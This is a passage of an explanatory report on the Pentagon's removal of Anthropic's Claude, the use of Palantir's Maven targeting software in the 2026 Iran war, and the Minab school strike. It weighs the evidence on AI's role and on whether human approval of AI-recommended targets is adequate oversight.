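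Lin and the appeals court also drew different conclusions from the same technical facts. Lin stressed that an installed model does not change and that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. The appeals court answered that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Both points are correct. Anthropic could not have stopped Claude during a battle, but it could have trained the next version to refuse a task. The Pentagon would then have had to catch the change in testing or keep the older model.

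The Pentagon can currently exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with agencies and contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.

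### The removal and the replacements

The litigation did not stop the phase-out. In March, Lin suspended the label under the 2010 law, but in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other label, citing the risk of judges managing military technology during an active conflict. A Pentagon memo from early March gave the department 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products.

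Removing Claude took longer than planned. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that in mid-September officials expected to have all classified AI work off Claude by October. 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, reported in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk that they had moved about 90% of it by then. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to a South Korean article by 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. 정 puts the delay at about two months, but the dates suggest little more than one.

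吳 also reports that several sources told the BBC the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. The BBC also cited a former defence official, who said that such tools do not simply plug in and out and that removing one after integration is painful.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made the change sound much easier, telling CBS on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He said that people who build AI applications choose the models themselves, but did not say which models now run in Maven.

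Both accounts could be true, since engineers can struggle for months with a change that users barely notice. Sankar has a commercial interest here, because he credits Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to choose and switch models. The slower account fits Michael's explanation from the spring that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that integrating a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. Users can quickly choose a model from AIP's menu, but only after engineers and security officials have added it.

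### What switching does to a supplier's terms

Anthropic had some bargaining power while Claude was the only advanced model on the classified networks, because replacing it took about seven months. It has much less now that several rivals are in place. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model, and cannot switch it off, can do little to enforce its terms except sue or refuse to supply the next version. Refusal does the Pentagon little harm if it can use another company's model. Hegseth made much the same point to Amodei in February, when he said many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

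Open-weight models give the supplier even less control. The developer publishes the model's parameters, so the customer can keep a copy and run it for as long as it likes. If Nvidia later changed its mind about military use, the military could still run Nemotron on its own servers.

Limits would hold better if all the main suppliers insisted on them, because the Pentagon would then gain nothing by switching. That now looks unlikely. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, reportedly with a "safety layer" that Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". The supply-chain label also makes it riskier for suppliers to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

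Training, like a contract, can limit a model's use. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and an "all lawful uses" clause does not undo that training. In the WARBENCH tests, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6. The tests used the ordinary versions, and companies can train military versions to refuse less. Still, the Pentagon could replace Claude over its contract terms and get a model that refuses more of its requests.

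Palantir is much harder to replace than any of the model makers because its software holds the data connections, permissions and workflows that every model in Maven depends on. The Pentagon is also making that software a permanent programme. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir turned Maven into the military's main command platform, it "would lock them in for a decade".

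## The Iran war, the Minab school strike and human oversight

When Palantir released its tank video in 2023, VICE objected that the human in it does "little more than ask the chatbot what to do" and then approve the answer. Palantir had said in the video that permissions limit what a language model can see and do, that AIP keeps a secure record of what operators do, and that a commander makes the decision. VICE called this an "illusion of safety and control" because the video offered no solution for models that make things up.

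Both positions can now be compared with events in a real war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Maven from the first day.

### What Maven did in Iran

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). They included over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped the military carry out these strikes, Harper reports. The figure covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't show how many targets Maven found.

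Stanley had explained Maven's role in more detail at a Palantir conference in March, saying that it replaces eight or nine separate systems, identifies the unit best placed to hit a target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. That is close to what was promised in the 2023 video, but it is unclear from Klare's account of the speech whether a language model or Maven's separate recommendation algorithm produced these courses of action.

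Reports conflict on what Claude did. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Klare describes a larger role, in which Claude enables Maven to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists after reading damage reports. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes the most to Claude, stating that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

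Some of this disagreement may come from different uses of the word "suggest". If an officer asks for all known missile batteries and a language model retrieves 300 from a database, the model has produced a target list, although analysts may have chosen every entry years earlier. No public record shows what officers asked Claude or how it answered.

### Fourteen seconds per strike

In the CBS interview in which he discussed replacing Claude, Palantir's Shyam Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks. With AI, he said, one person can do it in four hours, as Stan reports. Assuming a 40-hour week, the time per strike works out as follows:

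- before: 50 people × 80 hours ÷ 1,000 strikes = 4 person-hours
- with AI: 1 person × 4 hours ÷ 1,000 strikes = 0.004 person-hours, or about 14 seconds

This is a vendor's figure, and Sankar did not say which tasks it includes. He has also given a different figure in Fox News' *America is 'humiliating' adversaries with advanced military tech*, where he said that one person had done planning for the Iran war in two weeks, compared with six months for 50 people in the "Gulf War II" era. Two working weeks is twenty times as long as four hours. The two statements may refer to different kinds of planning, but Palantir has published no measurements to support either.

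Sankar's 14-second figure was for planning. Nobody can examine the evidence for a target in that time, but the figure may not include legal review or an assessment of the danger to civilians, and those checks could still take as long as they did before.

Sankar has spoken of 2,000 strikes in 48 hours, or 1,000 a day, in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*. If every target received half an hour of independent review, that pace would require 500 person-hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. That is feasible for a command with hundreds of analysts. A military can use fast planning software without skipping review, but review becomes the slowest step, and commanders in a hurry will be tempted to shorten it.

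### The strike on the school

On the morning of 28 February, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. At least 95 others were reportedly wounded.

Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, while the local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April, down from an earlier 168. Airwars' record also includes a lower minimum of 152 dead, apparently from before it had confirmed more of the names.

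The school had begun sending children home because the war had started. Many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first missile the principal and a teacher moved pupils into the prayer room, which the second missile then hit.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall separated the two by 2016, according to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The New York Times found other visible changes: the watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The school also had its own website.

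The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the military develop targets, still labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that one analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

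The Pentagon's target-development platform also showed users more general alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab does not name the platform, so it's unclear whether these alerts appeared in Maven.

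### Maven's recommendation and the missing reviewers

The most direct evidence against Maven comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

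The same investigation found that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The Pentagon had started a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian deaths through measures such as mapping where civilians are before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that keeping it would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. They were judging the programme in general, and nobody can be sure its staff would have spotted this school.

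Others blame people rather than AI. Albergotti's sources say the base was almost certainly a "deliberate" target, from a list that American analysts had compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike, but without comparing new satellite pictures with old ones they had little reason to doubt the label. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, because a simple internet search could have shown the school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

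Palantir's Sankar made a similar argument to CBS, saying that targeting is a process and that AI is not "picking the targets". Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the company has also said there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts can be reconciled. Analysts could have put the building on the list and failed to update it, Maven could have recommended it from that list, and an officer could have approved the recommendation with too little checking. In that case, the original mistake would have been human, and Maven would have passed it on faster and perhaps made it look more reliable.

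No public evidence shows that a language model caused the error. Bloomberg's account, as reported by EconoTimes, concerns Maven's recommendations and does not attribute them to Claude. However, the published evidence does not rule out that Claude summarised or ranked information about the site.

### The inquiry and the changes to Maven

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that this was the war crime of attacking a civilian object, EconoTimes reports. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal conviction requires. A genuine mistake about a building can be a defence, so how much commanders knew about the age of their data matters legally.

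The Pentagon has not published its own findings. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and that Central Command then held on to it. Cohen's sources also say leaders did not order the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An American official disputed that criticism, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage and the delay came from failures going back years.

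Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections. The report was still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information, of the kind that might have revealed the school's website, and strengthened the procedures for refreshing targets before a strike.

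These changes address the fault Albergotti describes and are a good use of AI. But Maven still can't correct the official intelligence databases, so an error it flags can remain there. More warnings also help little if commanders bypass them, as CNN's sources say they did in February.

### Earlier evidence from Somalia

In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after American forces began using Project Maven's computer vision there in December 2017. Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced harm, although supporters of military AI often argue that better information will protect civilians.

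The study can't establish that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used the software, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it. Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, which may have contributed to the increase. The study covers a period years before language models were added to Maven, so it provides no evidence about AIP's advice.

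Shabibi also retells a case from Syria that shows the limits of detection. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The one survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, says he and his two friends were on their way home from work. The American military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was misidentifying the people inside.

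### From approval to firing

Palantir's platform can already automate much of what follows a person's approval of a target. Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes that once an operator approves a target, the platform can connect the sensor that found it to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on using a phone or tablet. Some European armed forces have gone further than others in automating the link between sensor and weapon.

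The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. A decision-support system such as Maven, which recommends targets and plans to an officer, therefore falls outside the directive when used on its own.

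The boundary is less clear once the software is connected to a weapon. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if its software finds and prioritises them. A chain like the one Janes describes could arguably meet that definition. Even so, the directive requires special review by senior officials mainly for weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, so a system in which a person taps "approve" would generally not need it.

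The laws of war require commanders to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military, whatever software they use. The directive has no rule on how much time, information or independent advice a person needs before accepting a recommendation from a decision-support system.

### Whether human approval is enough

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that gave prompts and recommendations. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

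In a laboratory experiment, students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of the same events when it failed to prompt them. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time. The students were not trained officers, and the aid was far simpler than Maven, but the experiment shows that people can overlook correct information in front of them because a usually reliable machine fails to flag it or contradicts it.

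The Minab strike fits this pattern only in part. An officer who trusted Maven's recommendation without opening recent imagery may have shown automation bias, as Bloomberg's sources suggest. An officer who saw only the outdated label had no correct information to check it against. Commanders who bypassed warnings to save time deliberately accepted the risk. Training people to distrust the software would help with the first problem but do little about the other two.

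Those who think human control is adequate can point out that a person remains legally responsible and that people made deadly targeting errors long before AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had misidentified the building. Faster planning could also give staff more time for careful review. Critics such as Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare cites, fear that human approval could become "a mere formality". In *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, told Angelo (2026) that AI multiplies the errors already present in targeting.

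The evidence from Minab favors the critics. Even if a person made the final decision, as Petraeus believes, the people involved lacked current information, specialists in civilian harm were absent, and commanders reportedly ignored warnings. Palantir's permissions and records would not have prevented any of this, because neither corrects a false label in the data.

The Pentagon could test how well its reviewers catch mistaken targets, much as airports test security staff by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans. An exercise could put schools and clinics with outdated military labels into a target list and count how many the reviewers catch, with and without Maven's recommendations and at different speeds. The Pentagon could also publish how often officers reject a recommended target and how long they spend on each, figures it has not released for the Iran war.
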